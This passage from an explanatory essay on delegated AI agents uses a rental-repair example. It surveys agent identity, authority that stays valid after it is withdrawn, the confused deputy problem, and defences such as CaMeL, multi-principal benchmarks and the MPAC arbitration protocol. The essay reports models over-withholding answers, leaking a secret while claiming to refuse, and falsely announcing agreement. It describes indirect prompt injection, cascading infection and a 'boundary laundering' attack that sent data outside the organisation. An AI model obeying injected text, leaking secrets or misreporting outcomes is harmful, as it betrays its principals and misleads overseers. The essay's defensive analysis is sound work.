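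NIST is also still at an early stage. Its February concept paper asked for comments and received over 600 responses. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) began a series of posts on agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A practice guide is to follow, but *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned.

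The concept paper limits the initial project to agents inside enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The project therefore covers the letting platform's own broker but not an unknown contractor's agent.

Experts differ on how much is missing. Reid and colleagues consider the technology for linking an agent to its principal mature, while *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of several agents back to a person in a way every service can verify. Both can be right, because Reid and colleagues are discussing agents within one organisation, which can run a single authorisation server for all of them. In the repair, the platform, the bank and the contractor may each use a different server, and each would have to accept the others' records.

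### Authority that has gone stale

Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for a principal, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Ben can later revoke the mandate he granted, and the platform can shut the agent down. Neither action automatically applies to agents further down the chain. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops, and recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving each agent a time limit.

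Tokens can remain valid after the grant behind them is withdrawn in the same way. Under the standard, an exchange does not create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, and cancelling the first does not cancel the second unless someone builds that in. Suppose Ben withdraws his grant just after the broker obtains its one-hour token. If the server doesn't check the original grant again, the payment agent can wait almost an hour, exchange the token and pay within the following minute. Ben's money can leave his account up to 61 minutes after he withdrew permission. If the server rechecks the grant at every exchange, the maximum delay falls to one minute. If the bank also checks with the server at the moment of payment, the delay falls to almost nothing.

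Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute illustrate the problem with a purchasing agent. A company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation with a seller's agent over several days. Partway through, the company realises that it meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Whether the company must honour the deal is a separate, legal question.

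The simplest remedy is to check authority again just before the agent commits. The agent would have found the $10,000 limit and stopped. This requires an additional request, and a deal can fail because the access management system is briefly unavailable. The agent can also waste days negotiating if it learns of a new limit only at this final check, so a change of limit should interrupt it immediately. The check also depends on the recorded limit being correct. If the company had not yet noticed its mistake, the agent would have found a limit of $20,000 and gone ahead.

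Confirming the terms catches a different kind of error. Before committing, each agent produces a structured statement of the terms, such as the quantity, price and delivery date. Software can compare the two statements, and a person can read them. The organisations must first agree what the fields mean, such as whether "price" includes tax. If a person has to approve every statement, the process slows to human speed and risks prompt fatigue, so Reid and colleagues reserve human review for consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value.

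A clearance period gives the principal time to cancel after the agents agree but before the deal takes effect. It is the only one of these remedies that helps if a company discovers its mistake after the agreement. Part of the burden falls on the counterparty, since a seller has to hold stock, or a contractor has to keep a crew free, for a deal that may not happen.

Ana's hotel cost $150 a night, so if a fault had already forced a tenant out of the house, a two-day clearance period would add $300 to the bill. Delaying every such repair would pay for itself only if it prevented a $2,100 loss like Ana and Ben's in at least one case out of seven. A platform would do better to reserve clearance periods for large or irreversible commitments where waiting costs little.

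In the repair, rechecking Ben's limit would have changed nothing, because $7,400 was still below $8,000. A clearance period would have helped only if Ben had used it to read the original quote. Confirming the terms could have revealed the asbestos exclusion if the statement had a field for exclusions and the contractor's agent, not the broker, filled it in.

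## When one party's text uses another party's authority

A narrow token limits how much of Ben's money the broker can spend, but it does not show whose wishes the broker is carrying out. If text in the contractor's quote leads the broker to make a payment Ben never wanted, the bank still sees a valid token and a permitted amount. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models existed.

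### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

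A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The system should have checked whether the customer had permission to write to the file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the company added another. The output code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

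Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer who ran it and from the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protection.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the output file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't get the compiler to write there just by naming the file.

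The payment token from Ben's delegation chain works similarly, because it covers one payee and one amount. In an ordinary program, fixed code can attach the right token to each request. In a broker built on a language model, the model may choose the token, and its choice depends on everything it has read. Capabilities then limit the damage from confusion but don't prevent it. A $1,000 token cannot pay out $8,000, but the broker may still pay the $1,000 when it shouldn't. The token also doesn't limit what the broker writes in its messages.

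### Why a broker is easy to confuse

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as data but obeys as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it indirect when an attacker places the text in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an e-mail.

Suppose, in a variant of the repair, that the contractor's attachment contains text meant for software that leads the broker to reveal Ben's $8,000 limit. The contractor could then raise its quote from $7,400 to $8,000, which would cost Ben an extra $600. Every message would still come from an authenticated sender, and the payment would stay within Ben's limit.

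Part of the weakness comes from how models receive text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users, so they had to put everyone's messages into a single "user" role and label each one with the speaker's name. Because these labels are only text, another party can imitate them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts prompt injection with an attack on databases in which data runs as a command. Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so the NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

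A broker has to act on the requests the contractor is entitled to make, such as a request to phone before the crew arrives, so it can't ignore every instruction from the contractor. It also has to refuse requests that need Ben's or Ana's authority, although both kinds may appear in the same document.

The next agent in the chain may also trust the broker too much. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that lacks permission for an action can therefore ask one that has it, and the second agent may assume that someone has approved the request. In the repair, Ben's approval agent receives the contractor's words in a message from the platform, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are.

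### How an injection spreads

An injected instruction can include a direction to pass it on. Reid and colleagues call this cascading infection and cite a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari that calls it prompt infection. Each agent that obeys puts the instruction into its own messages, where other agents read it. The wording can change along the way, which makes the instruction harder for a filter to recognise. Each organisation may notice only something minor, such as an unexpected request to another service, while the instruction spreads among companies that have never dealt with one another.

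The best-known figures come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours in late January and identified 506 prompt injection attempts aimed at AI readers. If each attempt was in a separate post or comment, about one in 45 posts and comments contained one.

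The 506 are attempts, and the count does not show how many agents obeyed, so it cannot support the claim in Simula's abstract that manipulation between agents is effective. One actor made 61% of the attempts to get agents to send requests to the platform's software interface, and Reid and colleagues mention 60 duplicate posts from a single actor, so the attempts do not represent hundreds of independent attackers.

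A later study, *No Agent's Land*, examined 228,684 Moltbook posts over 17 days and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is much broader than prompt injection, so the two results do not show a rise in attacks. A letting platform that admits only identified contractors would probably face fewer injection attempts than an open network, but its broker can still receive documents they copied from elsewhere.

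### Filtering and paraphrasing

A filter removes or flags incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. It can be a fixed rule, such as one that strips invisible text from web pages, or a separate model that compares the text with the user's request. Other methods mark untrusted text or repeat the real task after it. Developers can also train the agent's model to give untrusted text less weight.

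These methods are easy to add to existing systems, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that most of them depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. A strict filter in a broker might also remove a contractor's warning not to enter a room, because the warning reads like a command.

Paraphrasing adds a second agent, which reads the untrusted text and rewrites it for the broker. Reid and colleagues recommend giving this agent no permission to act, so that it cannot make a payment or send an e-mail even if an injection succeeds against it. Rewording can also break up an instruction that would otherwise pass from agent to agent unchanged.

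The guarantee covers only the paraphrasing agent's own actions. That agent may still repeat the harmful instruction in different words, and the broker, which does have permissions, may then follow it. A paraphrase can also lose facts. In the repair, one more rewriting could drop the asbestos exclusion before it reached Ben.

### Labels of origin

A system can record where text came from instead of judging whether it looks suspicious. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label attached as programs use the data, and checks it before an action. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which record who may receive the data, from integrity labels, which record how far the system may trust it. A confidentiality label could stop Ben's limit from reaching the contractor, and an integrity label could stop the contractor's text from causing a payment.

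FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels messages, tool results and the arguments of each tool call. Before a call runs, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. If the labels and policy are correct, the protection holds no matter how persuasive the injected text is.

The difficulty is that nobody can trace precisely which part of a model's input influenced which part of its output. FIDES therefore assumes that everything the model read may have affected everything it wrote. Suppose only Ana may receive a message based on her asthma, and only Ben may receive one based on his limit. If the broker reads both, the people who may receive its next message are

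{Ana} ∩ {Ben} = ∅

The broker is then not allowed to write to anyone, even about the time of the visit. Integrity labels cause a similar problem. Once the broker has read the quote, all its later actions count as influenced by the contractor, so a rule that only Ben may cause payments would also block a deposit he asked for. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) confirms that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive when it combines the labels of everything the model has read.

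A person can approve exceptions, but too many requests can cause prompt fatigue. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also suggests looser rules for data with a verified origin, such as documents signed by a known source. A signature would show Ben that the quote came from the contractor, but not that the text was harmless, because the contractor might have written the injection.

### Planning before reading

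CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It splits the work between two models:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program with the steps to take.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls as variables, which the planning model never reads.
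3. When a step requires someone to read untrusted text, a second model does so. This model has no tools and can only return a value to the program.
4. The software tracks where each value came from and can check it against a policy before the next tool call.

For the repair, the program might fetch the quote, have the second model extract the price and exclusions, and send both to Ben's approval agent. Text in the quote could not add a step that reveals Ben's limit. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

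It does not guarantee that the extracted facts are true. An injection could still lead the second model to report falsely that the quote had no exclusions. The contractor could also influence which of the planned steps the broker takes. If the program skips the search for a second quote when a job is urgent, the contractor can prevent that search by describing the job as urgent.

A further weakness, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that the software that runs the plan uses a restricted form of Python, which makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. ELBA, a successor to CaMeL described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets the model that reads untrusted text use tools too, with labels restricting what it can do afterwards. Both CaMeL and ELBA resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo,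 a standard set of prompt injection tests.

### What happens between protected agents

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database in which the researchers had placed a prompt injection, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the message.

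The first two agents followed their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also e-mailed it to an outside address. The paper calls this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treated as untrusted became trusted when it reached the next.

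The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instruction. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so that data must be sent as a variable, which keeps the record of where it came from.

To measure the effect, the researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models in each configuration. The table's first column of results gives the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed with no attack and without CaMeL. The other columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

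| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

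The 67.6% is the mean of the five rows above it. The paper reports 71.7%, which does not match its figures for the five models.

GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, even though its rate without CaMeL was zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested. Flash Lite's low rate may partly reflect its weakness, since a model that fails most ordinary tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's. The 0.2% average also depends on the attacks in the test set. The researchers' own attack on the boundary between agents succeeded even though all the agents had CaMeL.

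The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before reading the data. An unprotected agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. The asbestos exclusion is one such surprise, and unless the program provides for exclusions, a broker could resist every injection and still send Ben an incomplete quote.

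The results also do not transfer directly to a broker with several principals. Multi-CaMeL covers systems in which each agent takes instructions from one parent, up to a single user at the top. But Ana and Ben are both users of the broker, and each may give instructions on some matters but not others, so the software would need a rule for whose words count as a trusted instruction at each step. The experiments used no data policies, so they did not test whether the system would stop a planned message from revealing Ben's limit to the contractor. The current software can also miss some indirect ways that untrusted data affects a value, so its guarantee is weaker in practice than in the design.

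### When the text came from a counterparty

If an injection in the quote costs Ben $600, the contractor and the platform have different things to explain. The contractor sent the document, so it is best placed to find out how the injection got there. It may have written the text deliberately. Michael Riegler, a researcher on the Moltbook assessment, says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". Or the contractor's agent may have copied the text from a supplier's data sheet without anyone noticing, and then the contractor can point Ben to the supplier.

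On an open network, it may be impossible to establish where a text came from. Moltbook let people edit existing posts without logging in, according to a disclosure that Reid and colleagues cite, so the name on a post did not prove who had written its current text. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* adds that one operator can run or take over many agents and deny owning them. A platform that identifies its contractors and keeps each text labeled with its origin can at least trace it to the party that submitted it.

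The platform has to explain why the contractor's text could affect the use of Ben's authority. Hardy traced the loss of the billing records to the permission Tymshare had added, not to the compiler's output code. The platform likewise decided which documents its broker would read, which secrets it would hold while reading them, and which actions it could take. Ben controlled none of those choices. SecurityBrief UK reports that the NCSC expects the designers, builders and operators of AI systems to limit what an injection can reach.

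Nobody has found a complete cure for prompt injection, so the platform had to decide whether to use a broker despite the risk. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Ben can therefore ask the platform why it considered the risk acceptable when his money was at stake.

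## What a broker does when its principals disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the date of the repair, before anyone knows about the asbestos. Ana wants the crew to come in two weeks, when she will be away, because the dust could set off her asthma. Ben wants them to come tomorrow, before the damage spreads. Each is entitled to ask, and neither is trying to trick the broker, but the broker cannot carry out both requests.

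### Why training does not supply an answer

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in two stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, which teaches it to produce one best response to each prompt. Then people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model that represents people's preferences as a single score. They train the assistant to earn high scores. Yang and colleagues point out that this score reflects the preferences of an average user. If Ana would rate a two-week delay at 10 and Ben would rate it at 1, the average of 5.5 hides their disagreement and doesn't show whose rating should count.

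The usual chat format adds to the problem because it puts Ana's and Ben's words under a single "user" role, with only labels to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues tried three styles of label and found that the style made little difference in a test of confidentiality. A separate role for each person might work better, but they did not test that.

They suggest that without an explicit rule, a model may favour assertive wording. Ben could then get his way just because he writes "I need the crew there tomorrow" while Ana asks whether it might be possible to wait.

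### The formula and its weights

Yang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), where a must be in F

N is the number of users. U₁(a) measures how well action a serves the first user's interests, including privacy, and w₁ is the weight given to those interests. Two kinds of rule restrict F, the set of permitted actions. Under a precedence rule, the agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with higher authority. Under an access rule, it may not reveal private information to anyone without permission to see it. The broker could therefore propose a two-week delay to Ben, but it could not tell him about the asthma.

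The next table applies the formula to the repair, with invented scores from 0 to 10 for each possible date.

| Crew arrives | Ana's score | Ben's score | Equal weights | Ben's weight 70% | Ana's weight 70% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tomorrow | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | **7.0** | 3.0 |
| In one week | 6 | 6 | **6.0** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| In two weeks | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | **7.3** |

Ana's and Ben's preferences stay the same from column to column, but the best date changes with the weights. The crew comes tomorrow if Ben's weight is above 60%, and in two weeks if it is below about 44%. If the platform ranks Ben above Ana on dates, the precedence rule leaves only "tomorrow" in F, so the weights no longer affect the date.

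The formula needs the weights as inputs, so someone outside the model has to set them. The two requests show what Ana and Ben want, but not how much each wish should count. If nobody sets the weights, the broker will still book a date, in effect using weights that nobody chose or can defend.

The operator is the obvious party to set the weights or the ranking, because it writes the broker's instructions and neither principal can fairly decide how much the other counts. It should also have to answer for the choice. Yang and colleagues argue that authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest decisions. Ana could then ask why the platform gave Ben a 70% weight, and whether it told her about the weighting before she signed up.

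Even equal weights depend on a judgement about scale. If Ana scored the dates from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, her wishes would count twice as much. One model in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that each person's scores add up to the same total. That makes the scores comparable, but it also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and a tenant with asthma may have more.

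### One agent with several principals in economics

Economists studied brokers with divided loyalties long before language models. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) analyses cases in which one agent's action affects several principals whose preferences typically conflict. The principals may have chosen the agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In the United States in 1972, agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of $695 billion in wholesale trade. In other cases the decision already belongs to the agent, as when state and federal governments both try to influence a firm.

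In one model, each principal separately offers the agent a payment that depends on the outcome. The principals can see the outcome but not what the agent did to reach it, and the agent responds to the total on offer. Together, the principals pay the least that would induce the agent to act as it does. But the agent may do the wrong thing, because each principal weighs only its own share of the joint benefit against the full cost of extra effort. For example, suppose better checking of quotes costs $60 and is worth $50 to each of two landlords. The checking is worth buying for the $100 joint benefit, but neither landlord pays for it because each counts only its own $50.

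The operator of a broker built on a language model, rather than the broker itself, earns the fees, and the operator decides how much checking to pay for. If Ben pays the operator and Ana does not, the operator also has a commercial reason to favour Ben.

Bernheim and Whinston describe a remedy in which the principals make their offers to an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. They stress that this works only if the principals cannot also approach the agent directly. By analogy, Ana and Ben could agree on joint instructions about the date, and the platform could stop either of them from privately sending the broker new ones.

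### Why principals exaggerate

In the table, Ana and Ben reported their scores honestly. Suppose Ana misreports one score, giving the next-week option a 2 instead of a 6. With equal weights, that option now scores 4.0, and the two-week delay, Ana's first choice, wins with 5.5.

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which an AI system tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. If the system serves only one person, that person benefits when it learns their preferences correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) examines the case where the system serves several people and combines their preferences, which gives each person an incentive to act as if they like or dislike something more than they do.

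Changing the formula does not solve this. Instead of adding the scores, the broker could pick the date whose lower score is highest, which protects whoever does worst. It would still pick next week if Ana gives that date a 2, but if she gives it a 0, the two-week delay wins again. According to a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a rule that doesn't use chance and gives nobody a reason to misreport must either limit the outcome to two options or let one person decide. Rules that use chance can meet the same condition only by choosing at random among similar rules.

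Fickinger and colleagues propose to discourage exaggeration by having people show their preferences through doing some of the work themselves. Anyone who pretends to prefer a different result then has to live with what their own work produces. Let β be the weight a person gives to those direct consequences compared with what the AI system does later. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is the best strategy whenever β is greater than M. A smaller β also helps. In a vote among three people on three options, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share of cases open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

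β is close to zero for someone typing a message to a broker, because writing "next week is impossible" takes no effort and carries no penalty. The platform could make Ana share the cost of any damage that occurs during a delay she requests, but that would deter a poor tenant more than a rich one. Asking for supporting evidence might be fairer, although Ana would have to share medical information.

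### Hidden information without hidden motives

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the economics of delegation to a supervisor agent that assigns work to other agents. They argue that problems arise when the agents have information the supervisor cannot easily observe and also have goals that may differ from its own. Agents can then hide what they know or do. The gap between what the principal intended and what happens is called agency loss. To reduce it, they suggest rules and rewards that make disclosure worthwhile for the agents.

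Rauba and colleagues' case has one principal and many agents, the reverse of a broker's, but the hidden information is similar. The broker has information about Ana's asthma and Ben's private ceiling, and neither of them can see how it weighed their requests. The argument about motives is weaker. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not behave like the rational actors of economic theory by saying that developers train the models to optimise an objective. Even if that is right, a broker can fail its principals without any goal of its own, for instance by losing track of who said what, and rewards for honesty would not fix that.

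### How well models follow a rule they receive

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a test with three kinds of scenario, and ran 26 models on it. The prompts state the rule for handling several users, so the test measures whether a model follows a given rule, not whether it can choose a fair one.

In the instruction scenarios, between two and ten users, each with an authority level, send requests. A chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it. In 304 cases, the model lists the requests it accepts. Its F1 score is twice the number of correctly accepted requests divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If a model accepts four requests, and three of them are among the five it should accept, it scores 2 × 3/(4 + 5), or about 67%. In another 1,298 cases, the model carries out the requests, and software checks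 details such as whether it kept to a 100-word limit. Execution accuracy is the share of these details it gets right.

In the 216 access scenarios, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. People not on the list try to gain access through pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing secret, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who receive what they ask for. In the 216 meeting scenarios, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant. People state their availability at the start in half of these scenarios, and the model has to ask for it in the rest.

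The following table gives results for nine of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Execution accuracy | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
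| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 86% to 62% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

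The disagreement may not explain the whole drop. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers kept only the users with the highest authority and gave the model one user's request at a time. GPT-4o mini improved by 5.8 percentage points and Qwen3-30B by 11.0, but GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7.1 points worse. Some of the conflict cases may contain harder tasks. When the researchers added a verified list of users and a detailed procedure for conflicts, Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, so an operator can't assume that a longer policy in the prompt will help.

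A high privacy score is not enough if the broker also withholds information it should share. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% on privacy but only 60.4% on utility, so it failed about four in ten of the people who had a right to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1% on privacy and 84.1% on utility. A broker like GPT-5.6 Sol might refuse to tell Ben when the crew is coming, while one like Claude Sonnet 5 would be more likely to reveal why Ana wants to wait. A model can do well on both measures, as GLM-5.3 did with 98.1% on privacy and 92.9% on utility.

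Privacy also declined over long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault, then gave away a secret session ID while still saying access was prohibited, a leak that a single test question would have missed.

Having other users in the conversation could help or hurt privacy. GPT-5.2 leaked secrets in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users also took part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing 20.2 points of privacy over a conversation with several users and 6.6 alone with the attacker.

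Meetings were the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3, the best model, succeeded in only 80.1% of cases, and success rates fell as groups grew. When the researchers kept the same calendars but let one organiser speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models they tested, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of several people. Llama 3 70B, for example, announced agreement on a meeting at 10:30 on Wednesday although a required participant had just said he could only come at 11:00 or 14:00.

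A language model played the users in the access and meeting scenarios. Replacing it with a weaker model lowered success in the meeting task by 3 to 28 points, so the 80.1% is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real broker would succeed. People who rated 60 of the cases found them plausible, giving a mean score of 4.18 out of 5.

The hierarchy in the instruction scenarios is also simpler than most real ones. In the scenarios, one person outranks another on everything, whereas Ben has authority over his money and Ana over her medical details. The test does not cover weights that differ between users or change with the subject. Yang and colleagues call the hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation".

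### Four ways to settle the date

Fixed precedence is the simplest rule. If Ben ranks first, the crew comes tomorrow, and Ana has to leave or put up with the dust. The rule is quick, ordinary software can apply it without calling the model, and nobody gains by exaggerating. It corresponds to the case in Gibbard's theorem where one person decides. Giving each principal priority on certain subjects is fairer, but the date of a repair affects both Ben's costs and Ana's home. Unless the law already gives one of them priority on dates, the operator has to do so in advance, which settles the dispute.

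A weighted compromise would bring the crew next week if both sides have equal weight and score the options honestly. This method suits cases where both sides can tolerate a middle option and nobody gains much by lying. Here the middle option could be the worst of the three, because the damage may spread within a week, while Ana is still at home. The broker would need to know this before it chose the middle option, but only Ana could explain her side, and she might not want Ben to hear it.

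Requiring everyone's agreement protects both principals and allows them to trade. If the work takes three days, Ben could offer to pay for Ana to spend three nights in a hotel at $150 a night so that the crew can come tomorrow. If waiting until next week would cost Ben more than $450 in further damage, and Ana would rather go to the hotel now than have the crew next week, both would do better than under the compromise. But either of them can block the work by saying nothing, and silence favours Ana because no repair happens in the meantime. The broker should also get each principal's acceptance directly from them, because a model may report a consensus that doesn't exist.

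Escalation means passing the dispute to an arbiter whom both principals accepted beforehand, such as a housing mediator. Ana could tell the mediator about her asthma without telling Ben, so the decision could take it into account. Ben would then have to accept a decision whose reasons he cannot fully check. Arbitration also takes time, and if the decision takes three days, Ben will already have lost his first choice. The platform's own staff might be faster, but they are poor arbiters if the platform earns its fee when the work is done.

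These rules work better together. The platform could give Ana and Ben a day to bargain, send the dispute to the mediator if they can't agree, and let urgent repairs, such as fixing a burst pipe, go ahead at once. Ana and Ben would need to know this before they disagree, since each will later prefer whichever rule favours them.

### How MPAC makes arbitration explicit

MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose for agents with different principals, turns a disagreement into a series of messages. It assumes that each principal has an agent. A separate program, the coordinator, receives the messages, puts them in order and enforces the rules. The dispute over the date could go as follows:

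1. Before acting, each agent announces an intent, which states its aim, what it will affect, its priority and when it expires. Ben's agent announces that a crew will enter the house tomorrow. Ana's agent announces that the house is to stay free of work for two weeks.
2. The coordinator sees that both intents concern the house on the same days and sends a conflict report. The report names the parties and gives the type and severity of the conflict.
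3. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can add its reasons.
4. If they remain in dispute, one of them escalates the conflict to the arbiter.
5. The arbiter sends a resolution. The coordinator checks that the arbiter has the authority to decide and records who decided, and at what stage.

Until an agent escalates a conflict, only the owners of the conflicting intents or a designated arbiter may resolve it. After that, only an arbiter or the party it was escalated to may do so. An agent cannot appoint itself arbiter, because the coordinator ignores requests for that role unless the session's policy allows them. The protocol also requires a way to reach a human for designated kinds of conflict.

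A session can let agents act first and report afterwards, or require the coordinator's authorisation before anything changes. Qian and colleagues recommend requiring authorisation in sessions between organisations. This requirement also suits repairs, since nobody can undo a crew's visit.

If no resolution arrives in time, the coordinator freezes whatever is in dispute and blocks new changes to it. In a shared document, that protects both sides' work. In the repair, a freeze keeps the crew out, which is what Ana asked for. If the freeze lasted two weeks, she would get her way without anyone deciding the dispute on its merits. An operator that adopts the protocol therefore has to choose the time limit as carefully as it chooses the arbiter.

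Qian and colleagues tried MPAC in seven demonstrations, mostly with agents built on Claude. In one, three agents planned a family trip. The father's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, while the mother's proposed a $220 guesthouse on the second. They settled on the guesthouse followed by camping. In another, two agents could not agree, so a third, instructed to act as a judge, decided for them. These demonstrations show that agents can use MPAC's messages to settle a dispute, but not that the results are fair.

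The paper also reports that three agents reviewed a set of code changes in 27 seconds with MPAC and 132 seconds without it. This was a single run, and the agents worked in parallel with MPAC but one after another without it. Much of the gain could come from working in parallel, which other coordination methods also permit.

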